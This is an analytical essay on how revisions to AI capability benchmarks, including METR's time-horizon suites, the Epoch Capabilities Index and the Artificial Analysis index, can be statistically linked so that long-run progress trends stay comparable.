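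In an *anchor-task design*, different groups take different forms, but the two forms share some tasks. Results on these anchor tasks show how much stronger one group is than the other, and the statistician attributes the remaining difference in scores to the forms. Of the three designs, only this one can include retired models. METR has stored runs for such models and left 102 tasks unchanged, so it could compare old and new models on those tasks.

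### A link for METR's two suites

For time horizons, a natural scale is the base-2 logarithm, on which one unit is one doubling. A linear link on this scale has the form:

log₂(new) = *a* + *b* × log₂(old)

If the slope *b* is 1, the revision multiplies every horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. If *b* is greater than 1, the revision stretches the scale and progress looks faster. Ordinary least squares, applied to the seven pairs of estimates in METR's January announcement, gives this result, with horizons in minutes:

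log₂(new) = −1.53 + 1.26 × log₂(old)

| Horizon on the old suite | Typical horizon on the new suite |
|---|---|
| 5 min | 2.6 min |
| 10 min | 6.3 min |
| 30 min | 25 min |
| 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 2 hours | 2 h 25 min |
| 4 hours | 5 h 47 min |

Horizons under about an hour are shorter on the new version, and longer ones increase. If one model's horizon is twice another's on the old version, it is about 2.4 times the other's on the new version.

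The link also converts growth rates. If the old horizon doubles every 165 days, its base-2 logarithm rises by 1 in that time, and the new horizon's rises by 1.26. The new horizon therefore doubles every 165 / 1.26 = 131 days, which matches the figure METR found for models since 2023. METR fitted its trends to largely the same estimates, so the match is not independent confirmation.

The slope depends heavily on which models supply the pairs.

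| Pairs used | Slope | What a 165-day doubling time becomes |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 1.26 | 131 days |
| Without the two GPT-4 versions | 1.03 | 160 days |
| With GPT-4o in place of the two GPT-4 versions | 1.26 | 131 days |
| Only the four OpenAI models | 1.34 | 124 days |
| Only the three Anthropic models | 1.01 | 164 days |

Without the two GPT-4 versions, the stretch almost disappears. The five remaining models all have old horizons of 56 minutes or more, so they give only a rough estimate of the slope, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 1.5. METR also ran GPT-4o on both suites, although it is not in the announcement's main table. Replacing the two GPT-4 pairs with the GPT-4o pair brings the slope back to 1.26, so the stretch does not depend on a fluke in the GPT-4 estimates.

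GPT-4o still comes from the same company and line of models. The OpenAI models alone give a much steeper link than the Anthropic models alone. If the company explains this difference, it would violate the condition that the rule must not depend on the group. But the three Anthropic models are all recent and strong, so the difference could equally come from the part of the scale they cover. A weak Anthropic model with results on both suites would help separate the two explanations. METR re-estimated 14 models but printed pairs for only seven, so its public data should allow a better link than this one.

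Ordinary least squares gives a different line depending on which version's horizons are being predicted. Predicting new horizons from old ones gives a slope of 1.26, while predicting old from new and inverting the result gives 1.28. The textbook's linear method avoids this by matching the mean and standard deviation of the two sets of scores, so the slope is the new standard deviation divided by the old one, here 1.27. The three slopes are close because the old and new estimates correlate at 0.99. The choice of method would matter more with noisier pairs.

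Three models left out of the seven-pair fit provide a test of its predictions. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists the new horizon estimates for two of them, taken from METR's leaderboard after the March correction.

| Model | Old suite | Prediction from the link | New suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 5.7 min | about 5 min |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 114 min | 136 min | 100.5 min |
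| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 min | 230 min | 223.7 min |

For GPT-4o and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the link predicts the new estimate much better than the unconverted old estimate does. It does worse for Opus 4.1, whose horizon fell although the link predicts a rise. Errors of this size are normal for a link based on seven models. For example, Grok 4 had an old horizon of 109 minutes and no new estimate in the announcement. The link converts this to 128 minutes, with a 95% prediction interval from about 62 to 265 minutes. The link is therefore more useful for adjusting a trend than for restating a single retired model's horizon.

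Readers who skip the conversion can get comparisons that neither suite supports. The same list gives GPT-5 a horizon of 137.3 minutes, which matches its estimate on the old suite, and Claude Opus 4 a horizon of 100.4 minutes, which matches its estimate on the new suite. These figures make GPT-5's horizon appear 1.4 times as long as Opus 4's. In METR's January estimates, it was 1.6 times as long on the old suite and 2.1 times as long on the new one.

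A link is also unreliable outside the range of its data. METR's hybrid trend since 2019 leaves its three earliest estimates unconverted, which assumes that the revision would not have changed them. Converting them with the link would cut GPT-2's horizon from 2 seconds to 0.3 seconds, shorter than any task in the suite, and would shorten the doubling time since 2019 from 196 to 155 days. No model with a horizon under three minutes was tested on both suites in METR's comparison, so we can't tell from these data which treatment is more accurate.

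### Costa's audit

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, fitted the same kind of line to seven models and found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. The January estimates give 1.26, so Costa must have used different inputs. Costa does not list the seven pairs but cites METR's page of current estimates as of 12 August 2026, where METR had corrected its curve-fitting mistake on 3 March.

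The correction can explain the difference. It lowered Opus 4.5's new horizon from 320 to 293 minutes and barely changed Opus 4's. Using these two corrected values reduces the slope from 1.26 to 1.25. For the slope to fall to 1.206 with the other three horizons unchanged, the two GPT-4 horizons would have to rise by about 15%, to around 4 minutes. A rise is plausible because the correction tended to lengthen the 50% horizons of weak models.

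Costa probably used the same seven models. When he left out one model at a time, the slope ranged from 1.126 to 1.275. The January values give a range of 1.18 to 1.33, which is higher but equally wide.

Costa therefore very likely paired corrected new estimates with old ones that METR had not corrected. Removing the penalty on steep curves brings the estimates for strong and weak models closer together. If METR had removed it from both series, the spread would have shrunk in both and the slope would have stayed near 1.26. Costa's slope seems to combine the effects of changing the suite and changing the curve fitting, so 1.26 is the better estimate of the suite's effect alone. However, the intervals for the two slopes overlap almost entirely, so the data can't distinguish them.

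Either estimate leaves the size of the stretch very uncertain. Under Costa's interval, a 165-day doubling time could become anything from 119 to 162 days. He calculated that seven models give an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%, and that detecting a 10% difference would take 31 models. Even a 10% difference would change a doubling time of 165 days to 150.

The number of models required also depends on how widely their horizons are spread, because a wider spread determines the slope more precisely. If half of the models had horizons near five minutes and half near five hours, about 16 would be enough instead of 31. But with models only at the two ends, the evaluator could not tell whether the link curves in between.

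Costa's other example shows how much the scale matters. He compared six models on the multiple-choice test MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, expressing the scores in four ways.

| How scores are expressed | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 1.31 |
| Logarithms of the percentages | 1.98 |
| Log-odds (logit) | 0.98 |
| The normal-curve equivalent (probit) | 1.04 |

The new test seems to widen the gaps between models by almost a third in percentages, but to lower every model's score by a similar amount in log-odds. A uniform drop in log-odds can widen the gaps in percentages. Suppose two models score 80% and 90% on an old test, and a harder version lowers the log-odds of both by exactly one unit. Their new scores are 60% and 77%, so the gap grows from 10 to 17 points.

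Log-odds and probits suit percentages better because they allow for the limits at 0% and 100%, but Costa warns that this doesn't make either one correct. He treats the comparison as a stress test because MMLU-Pro also has different questions, answer options and reasoning demands. With six models, the interval for the log-odds slope runs from 0.79 to 1.16, so a slope near 1 is weak evidence of a uniform shift. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take 23 models.

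His sample sizes assume that additional models would be as noisy and as widely spread as the existing ones. He also notes that ordinary least squares treats the old scores as exact. Errors in those scores pull the slope towards zero, though probably not by much for METR's seven models, because their old horizons span almost six doublings.

### Linking through shared tasks

An anchor-task design needs an item response model. The *two-parameter* version gives the probability that a test-taker with ability *θ* solves task *j* as:

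*p* = σ(*a*ⱼ × (*θ* − *b*ⱼ))

Here *b*ⱼ is the task's difficulty and *a*ⱼ its *discrimination*, which determines how sharply the task separates stronger from weaker test-takers. The function σ is the same one METR uses.

This model doesn't determine its own scale, because replacing every *θ* with *Aθ* + *B*, every *b* with *Ab* + *B* and every *a* with *a*/*A* leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Software therefore fixes the scale arbitrarily, often by giving the test-takers an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) rescales this way after each round of fitting a similar model to whole-benchmark scores. Separate fits to two groups of AI models produce different scales, and the anchors show how to convert one into the other.

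In the following invented example, an evaluator fits one model to old AI systems and another to newer, stronger ones.

| Anchor task | Difficulty in the old fit | Difficulty in the new fit |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | −1.5 |
| Medium | 0 | −1 |
| Hard | 2 | 0 |

The tasks seem easier in the new fit only because the new scale sets its zero at the average of a stronger group. All three difficulties follow the rule new = 0.5 × old − 1, so *A* is 0.5 and *B* is −1. An old system with an ability of 2 on the old scale has an ability of 0 on the new one, and its chance of solving the hard task is 50% on both.

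Real estimates contain errors, so no single line fits all the anchors. A simple method chooses *A* and *B* to match the mean and standard deviation of the difficulties. But a task that almost every model fails has a very uncertain difficulty, and one such task can distort the result. Stocking and Lord (1983) proposed comparing expected scores instead. Their method chooses *A* and *B* to make this sum as small as possible:

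Σ_θ [ Σⱼ σ(*a*ⱼ(*θ* − *b*ⱼ)) − Σⱼ σ((*a*′ⱼ/*A*)(*θ* − *Ab*′ⱼ − *B*)) ]²

The first inner sum is the expected number of anchors solved at ability *θ* under the new fit's parameters, and the second is the expected number under the converted old parameters (marked with a prime). The outer sum covers a range of abilities. A large error in the difficulty of a nearly impossible task hardly changes the expected score, so it has little influence on the link.

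*Fixed-parameter calibration* avoids the conversion. The evaluator keeps the anchors' old difficulties and discriminations and estimates only the abilities of new models and the parameters of new tasks. New results appear directly on the old scale, and published scores never have to change. Habba and colleagues (2026) have applied this method to growing collections of language-model benchmarks. However, errors in the anchors carry over into everything added later.

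METR's time horizon looks like an item response model whose scale is already fixed. The logarithm of the horizon acts as the ability and the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty, although each AI model, rather than each task, has its own slope. Since METR measures difficulty in human minutes instead of estimating it from AI results, horizons from any two suites should in theory be on the same scale without linking. The seven pairs suggest that they aren't, because tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty for AI. METR could link the suites by estimating how difficult each of the 102 unchanged tasks is for AI models and using those tasks as anchors.

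### Two precedents from school testing

Anchors only work if test-takers meet them under the same conditions. This became clear in 1986 at the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which surveys what American pupils know. Reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds had dropped implausibly far in two years. Many of the questions were the same as in 1984, but they appeared in different booklets, in a different context and with different timing.

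In 1988, NAEP ran bridge studies in which random groups of pupils took the reading questions under either the 1984 or the 1986 conditions. The changed conditions explained a substantial part of the drop in reading scores. Beaton and Zwick, who reported on the investigation, concluded that a measure used to track change should itself stay the same.

METR's unchanged tasks, when used as anchors, have the same weakness, because most old results on them come from Vivaria and new ones from Inspect. METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems, and these runs serve as its bridge study. A line fitted to the five pairs of results has a slope of 1.13, so the new infrastructure and scaffold might account for about half of the stretch from 1 to 1.26. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.4, and the slope depends mainly on GPT-4o. An analyst who linked the suites through the unchanged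 tasks would mistake any effect of the new infrastructure and scaffold for a change in the models' ability.

PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, uses repeated questions to link its rounds and publishes the uncertainty of the link. Some repeated questions become relatively easier or harder between rounds, so a different selection of anchors would have given a slightly different link. PISA calls the resulting uncertainty the *link error* and includes it in the standard error of a change:

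standard error of change = √(*SE*₁² + *SE*₂² + link error²)

Suppose a country's average has a standard error of 3 points in each of two rounds. Without a link error, the 95% margin for the change is about 8 points. The link error for reading between 2012 and 2015 was about 5 points, which widens the margin to 13. Testing more pupils would reduce the standard errors of the two averages but not the link error. The link error affects all countries in the same direction, so it cancels out in comparisons between two countries in the same round.

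METR's confidence intervals show how much a horizon could vary within one suite, but they do not include the uncertainty from linking the two suites. That uncertainty also affects any growth rate that combines results from both.

In 2015, PISA moved most countries from paper to computers. It had tested the change in a field trial that randomly assigned students to one or the other. Some questions were harder in one format, so PISA gave them separate parameters and used questions that worked the same way in both formats to link the results. Evaluators could handle a change of infrastructure similarly, by running models on both the old and new systems and using only unaffected tasks as anchors. However, METR's five models are too few to identify those tasks reliably.

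### Too few models, and too closely related

School tests estimate the difficulty of a question from the answers of hundreds or thousands of pupils. OpenEval, the archive of individual results described in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, has between 11 and 252 models per dataset. If every model had an even chance of solving a task with a discrimination of 1, and the evaluator knew the models' abilities exactly, the standard error of the task's difficulty would be 2/√*n* for *n* models, or 0.6 with 11 models and 0.13 with 252. An error of 0.6 changes the predicted chance of success from 50% to 65%, and real errors are larger because few tasks give every model an even chance.

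Repeated runs add little information because they usually have the same outcome, and related models add less than the same number of unrelated models would. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) had results for 1,823 to 5,000 open models on each of five benchmarks. Many were versions of the same few base models, such as Qwen and Llama. Keeping one model for each combination of owner and family left only 204 to 673 models per benchmark for comparing rankings.

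Costa cites simulations in which small or clustered samples of models made task difficulty estimates and rankings unstable. For a suite with a few dozen models, a linear link between total scores may therefore be safer than a two-parameter model with two unknowns for every task. The linear link requires estimating only two numbers in total, but it needs models that have run on both versions.

### Anchors that leak

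Anchor tasks have to stay in use for years, which gives them more time to leak into training data. A leak does more damage to an anchor than to an ordinary task because it distorts the scale itself.

Suppose an evaluator uses fixed-parameter calibration with anchors of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. A new model solves 73% of them, so its ability is 1. It solves a new task, also with discrimination 1, in 27% of runs, so that task has a difficulty of 2. Now suppose the model had seen some of the anchors in training and solved 88% of them. Its ability would appear to be 2, and the new task's difficulty would appear to be 3. The evaluator would then overstate by one unit the ability of every later model measured on tasks calibrated from this model's results, even if those later models had never seen the anchors.

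According to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), METR's 34 public tasks could leak into training data if they served as anchors, although their public listings ask developers not to train on them. If an analyst anchored one link on the public tasks and another on the private ones, a difference between the two links would be a warning sign.

Such a difference would not prove a leak. On one public task, in which the model has to find a formula, the success rate rose from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 83% for Claude Opus 4.6. As with the RE-Bench tasks, the improvement may be real. Keeping anchors private lowers the risk of a leak, but outsiders then can't check the link between versions.

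### Tasks that are harder for some model families

A common scale assumes that tasks have the same relative difficulty for every model. Psychometricians call violations of this assumption *differential item functioning*. For example, a test question shows it if boys and girls of equal overall ability have different chances of answering correctly.

Zheng and Yang looked for the same pattern in five families of open models (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi). They first estimated how likely each model was to answer each question correctly, allowing for many separate abilities but ignoring the model's family. They then measured how much easier or harder each question was for a family than this estimate implied. To see whether these differences affected rankings, they kept only the half of the questions where the differences were smallest and weighted them to preserve the original mix of subjects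 and difficulty. They chose the questions using models from half of the owners and ranked models from the other half, then swapped the halves.

Overall rankings changed little, and only 2.5–4.2% of all pairs of models from different families switched places. Among these pairs, those with original scores within one percentage point of each other switched much more often. The table shows how often these close pairs switched with the selected questions and with random selections of the same size and mix.

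| Benchmark | Selected questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four of the five benchmarks, removing the questions with large differences between model families reversed the order of far more pairs of models with close scores than removing questions at random. Part of this effect also appeared between models of the same family, so differences between families don't explain all of it. No family benefited consistently across the benchmarks, so an evaluator can't correct the problem by subtracting a fixed amount from one family's scores.

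Zheng and Yang's result bears on the choice of anchors, although they did not link two versions of a benchmark. Suppose a link uses 20 anchors, and five of them are one unit easier for Qwen models than for other models of equal ability. The anchors are then 0.25 units too easy for Qwen on average, so the link overestimates Qwen models' ability by about that much. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, an error of this size adds six percentage points to its estimated chance. If the maintainers replace those five anchors in the next revision, Qwen's scores will seem to fall even though the models have not changed.

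An error in the link between versions that favours one model family cancels out of the growth rate if that family supplies the best models throughout. But if the lead passes from one family to another between versions, as it did from OpenAI to Anthropic in METR's series between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the error looks like a change in the speed of progress. Zheng and Yang studied open models on short questions, so their work doesn't show how large such errors are for leading models on tasks that take hours.

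## Can an index built from many benchmarks carry the trend?

A link between two versions of one benchmark depends on the few models that ran on both. An index built from many benchmarks can use far more results, because most models run on several benchmarks and most benchmarks have models in common with others. If such an index works, the trend can continue even when individual benchmarks saturate or change.

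The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho and colleagues predict a model's score on a benchmark with this formula:

score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the AI model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. The formula is the two-parameter item response model, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. An AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

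A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. When capability rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21), but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML (slope 0.08).

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover about seven benchmarks per model, or about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, then used least squares to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched the scores.

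An invented example shows how this puts models on one scale even when they were tested on different benchmarks. Model K was tested only on an old benchmark, model M only on a new one, and model L on both. Both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and the old one has a difficulty of 0.

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model K | 50% | – | 0 |
| Model L | 88% | 27% | 2 |
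| Model M | – | 73% | 4 |

L scored 88% on the old benchmark, which gives it a capability of 2. It scored 27% on the new benchmark, so the new benchmark's difficulty is 3, one unit above L's capability. M scored 73% on the new benchmark, so its capability is 4, one unit above that difficulty. If M were run on the old benchmark, it should score about 98%.

One shared model is enough only because the slopes are known. If the new benchmark's slope were 0.5, the same scores would put M at 6, and the gap between L and M would be twice as large. Running K on the new benchmark would distinguish the two slopes, because K should score 5% if the slope is 1 and 12% if it is 0.5. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, the conclusion about whether progress from L to M was twice as fast would therefore depend on a seven-task difference in K's score.

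### A scale with no zero or unit of its own

As in any item response model, shifting or rescaling all the values together leaves the predictions unchanged, so the scores alone can't determine the scale. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 to fix the zero point, and its slope to 1 to fix the unit. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

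The published index now uses two models instead of a benchmark to set its scale. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model's score is relative to these two. Epoch has also replaced least squares with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible scores for every model except the two whose scores are fixed.

All the values come from one joint calculation, so new results can change the scores of old models. Suppose a fourth model, N, scores 88% on the old benchmark in the example and 50% on the new one. N's results suggest that the new benchmark has a difficulty of 2, while L's suggest 3. A least-squares fit to the log-odds puts the difficulty at 2.5, which lowers L from 2 to 1.75 and M from 4 to 3.5, even though nobody has rerun either model.

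Results for the two reference models have a wider effect. In the next example, new results raise GPT-5's capability, before rescaling, from 3.0 to 3.1, and nothing else changes.

| | Capability before rescaling | Index score before | Index score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 130 | 130 |
| Older model | 2.6 | 142 | 140.9 |
| GPT-5 | 3.0, then 3.1 | 150 | 150 |
| Newest model | 4.0 | 170 | 166.4 |

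The gap between the older and the newest model shrinks by 9%, and so does any growth rate between models other than GPT-5, but the ratio between two such growth rates stays the same. Epoch AI's *FAQ* therefore calls absolute values and slopes meaningless and treats relative changes in slope as the sign of faster or slower progress.

In practice, old scores have moved little. OpenAI's o1 has 142.3 points in one edition of the index and 142.7 in a later one. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the 0.4-point difference would be about a 6% change in the horizon. By comparison, METR's move to TH1.1 changed GPT-5's horizon by 55%. The index is steadier because a change in one benchmark affects only part of the data. Even so, a trend should use scores from a single edition, because changes from re-estimation would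 otherwise look like progress.

The method can also test whether progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. The ratio between the two rates, 1.95, doesn't depend on how they fixed the scale. But this is weaker evidence of a speed-up than it looks, because their method for detecting accelerations also reported one in 38% of simulated datasets that contained none.

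### One number for many abilities

The formula assumes a single number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues concede this is false but wanted to see whether the simplest version would be informative. The formula predicts scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results. But its errors follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, where a model has to recognise places in images, while Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench.

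*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption on individual questions, using more than 4,000 AI models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. It compared how well different statistical models predicted answers left out of the fit, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A statistical model with a single general ability scored 0.90, and adding a separate ability for each benchmark raised the score to 0.95.

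Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as rankings on tests of the same capability, which supports a general index of capability. Rankings on safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly, even when the benchmarks were supposed to measure the same thing, so a similar index of safety would have little basis.

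A long trend depends on a general ability even more than a ranking does. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The older benchmarks include WinoGrande, HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense with short questions, whereas many newer ones require agents to write software or operate a computer. The early part of the trend is therefore based largely on different skills from the recent part. If an advance helps agents much more than it helps models answer short questions, the index may show it as faster general progress.

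Epoch partly addresses this by publishing separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent reanalysis, estimates four abilities for each model. It also drops eight benchmarks that people find easy and scores each model separately at each level of reasoning effort, so its scores differ from Epoch's even though it fixes the same two models at 130 and 150.

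### Scores from different set-ups

Epoch runs some of the benchmarks itself with consistent settings, but it takes most results from public leaderboards and developers' reports. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that these outside results generally come from different scaffolds. They left out systems with scaffolds built for one benchmark, such as the many agents for SWE-bench Verified. They also suggest that users restrict the index to benchmarks they trust or give those benchmarks more weight.

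Averaging over benchmarks reduces the effect of an error in any one of them. Suppose a better scaffold raises a model's score on one benchmark from 50% to 60%. With a slope of 0.21, the model's index score would rise by about 1.9 points if it were based on that benchmark alone. If it were based on seven similar benchmarks, including that one, it would rise by about 0.3 points.

Averaging doesn't help if the same error affects most of a model's results. Developers may publish only their best scores, and newer models may have had better scaffolds on every benchmark. Epoch AI counters the first problem with its own runs and independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. The second is harder to correct, because a better scaffold raises a newer model's scores just as greater capability would. In its summary of the paper, Epoch AI calls for evaluation infrastructure that would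 make scores comparable.

The rule for choosing among a model's settings is another source of error. An earlier edition of the index, shown in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, scored each level of reasoning effort separately, such as GPT-5 mini at medium effort. Epoch AI now takes each model's highest score on each benchmark. This is meant to capture the upper end of what a model can do, but a model tested at six effort levels has more chances of a lucky result than a model tested at one.

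The change may also have altered the scale. At launch, the index assigned 150 to GPT-5 at medium effort, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. If it now assigns 150 to GPT-5's best results at any effort level, the 20 points between the two reference models represent a larger difference in capability than before.

### New, split and repaired benchmarks

Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on a new benchmark, so most of its results lie on the flat part of the curve, where a large difference in capability hardly changes the benchmark score. The first model to do well may then get too high a capability estimate, because the benchmark is easier than estimated. The model's estimate could fall as more results arrive, so the newest part of the trend is the most likely to change.

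Epoch AI used to require four benchmark scores for each model, but it now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%. It does not apply this rule to benchmarks, so the difficulty estimate for a benchmark that nearly every model fails can still be very uncertain.

Dividing a benchmark also changes its influence on the combined estimate. Suppose a model has results on three benchmarks with equal slopes, which separately imply capabilities of 1, 1 and 4. The combined estimate is about 2. If the maintainers split the third benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the implied capabilities become 1, 1, 4 and 4. The combined estimate rises to 2.5, although the model has answered the same questions.

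Something similar can happen in the actual index, where FrontierMath counts as two benchmarks, one for Tiers 1–3 and one for Tier 4. Ho and colleagues propose fitting the method to individual questions, which would remove the double weight but require data that many benchmarks don't publish. There would also be too few models for estimating each question's difficulty, a problem that *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) raises for AI benchmarks in general.

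An index can handle a revised benchmark by treating the old and corrected versions as separate benchmarks, as Epoch AI does with FrontierMath. Epoch also rescales the old scores so that a perfect result on the sound problems counts as 100%. In the old Tier 4, 40% of the problems had errors, so GPT-5.5 Pro's 39.6% becomes 66%, and GPT-5.5's 35.4% becomes 59%. The models scored 78.0% and 72.5% on the corrected set, so rescaling closes only about two-thirds of the gap between their old and corrected scores.

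The remaining gap need not distort the index, because each version has its own difficulty and slope. But when a model has run on both versions, Epoch uses only the corrected score. Although this avoids counting the same problems twice, it discards the most direct evidence of how the versions compare, so Epoch has to connect them through other benchmarks.

### An index that replaces its parts

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, by contrast, is a weighted average of scores on about ten evaluations, and Artificial Analysis changes the evaluations and weights with each major version. When it replaces an evaluation with a harder one, scores fall, whereas Epoch's index would give the harder benchmark a higher difficulty.

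GPT-6 Astra scores 61 points on version 4.1.1 of the index and 53 on version 4.3, although the model did not get worse. Version 4.1.1, from August 2026, was a minor update that mainly replaced the AI models that grade some of the answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most scores moved by less than a point and that the largest increase was 2.7 points. The next two versions, both from September, made much larger changes.

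| Evaluation | Weight in version 4.1 | Weight in version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional tasks) | 20% | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench | 16% (version 2.1) | 10% (version 4.0) |
| τ³-Bench Banking (customer service) | 14% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge and hallucination) | 12% | 15% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8% | 10% |
| GPQA Diamond | 6% | – |
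| AA-LCR (long documents) | 6% | 5% |
| CritPt (physics) | 6% | 10% |
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | – | 15% |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | – | 10% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | – | 5% |

Evaluations that were not in version 4.1, counting the new Terminal-Bench, make up 40% of version 4.3. Artificial Analysis also corrected answer keys in AA-LCR and changed how it scores several other evaluations. It wanted harder and more realistic tasks, and more private ones that developers can't train on. It had delayed some of these changes to keep the index stable while companies released major models.

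Artificial Analysis rescored older models. Its announcements include enough results to compare several of them, and Willison (2026) noted two more on his blog in August.

| Model | Version 4.1 or 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 38 | −14 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 | 26 | −16 |
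| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 | 36 | −17 |

Lower-scoring models generally lost more, so the gaps grew. A least-squares line through the six pairs has a slope of 1.34, so a 10-point gap on the earlier versions typically becomes about 13 points. Progress from one model to the next would look about a third faster.

The order of the models changed too. Opus 5 was two points ahead of Astra and is now two points behind, and DeepSeek V4 Pro went from one point ahead of Luna to two points behind. These gaps are small and may partly reflect noise or rounding. But no rule for converting old total scores to new ones could reproduce the new order, because it would have to turn some higher old scores into lower new ones.

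Replacing even one benchmark can noticeably change the measured progress. Astra led its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 4 points on version 4.2 and by 6 points on version 4.3. Artificial Analysis gives Astra a lead of 19.2 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which contributes 1.9 points to the gap.

Rescoring makes the models in the current table comparable, but scores collected from old announcements don't form a meaningful trend. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports a top score of 51 on version 4.0 in January 2026. The top score was 60 in June, 63 in August and 53 in September. A reader who plotted these scores together could wrongly conclude that AI capability fell by ten points between August and September.

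By late November, the index had reached version 5.0.1, and none of version 4.1's components remained unchanged. Artificial Analysis now weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability equally. Its policy on old scores also differs from Epoch's. AA-Briefcase compares the work of different models to produce Elo ratings, which can shift when new models join. Artificial Analysis therefore freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index. This keeps old scores stable within a version, but later comparisons can't correct a rating that was wrong at the start.

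### CAISI's fixed conditions

An evaluator can avoid much of the uncertainty about set-ups by running all the tests itself. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated a common capability scale from 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five domains. It published the results on 1 May with its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from China.

CAISI's method is also inspired by item response theory, but its unit is easier to interpret. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. A model with a 50% chance would have a 75% chance with 200 more points and a 90% chance with 400 more.

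CAISI concluded from this scale that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. A lag in months is better than a difference in points because it doesn't depend on the scale's zero or unit. If CAISI doubled every score, the leading models' trend would become twice as steep, but DeepSeek would still be eight months behind. The lag does depend on which benchmarks CAISI includes.

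According to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), CAISI ran models in Inspect's ReAct scaffold, with a budget of one million weighted tokens on two of the agent benchmarks and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek's results, so it could not pick those on which the model did badly.

Critics objected that PortBench, a private test in which models translate command-line programs into other programming languages, disadvantages open models because their developers can't prepare for it. The objection is weak if preparation means training on similar tasks, since a general measure of capability shouldn't reward that. But committing to a set of benchmarks in advance doesn't guarantee that the set is balanced. CAISI could test how much PortBench matters by estimating the lag again without it.

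Another objection was that DeepSeek might do better in a more elaborate scaffold, which is a risk with any fixed scaffold. A fixed token budget carries the same risk. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) varied the budget in its tests and describes capability as a curve over the computation a model uses rather than as a single score.

Suppose an old model scores 40% with one million tokens and 42% with ten million, while a new model scores 55% and 75%. The gap between them is 15 points with the smaller budget and 33 with the larger one. Both are fair comparisons under fixed conditions, but they give very different rates of progress. CAISI's design could measure both rates by estimating a separate trend for each budget, but this would require running every model more than once.

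## How should a revision be planned and published?

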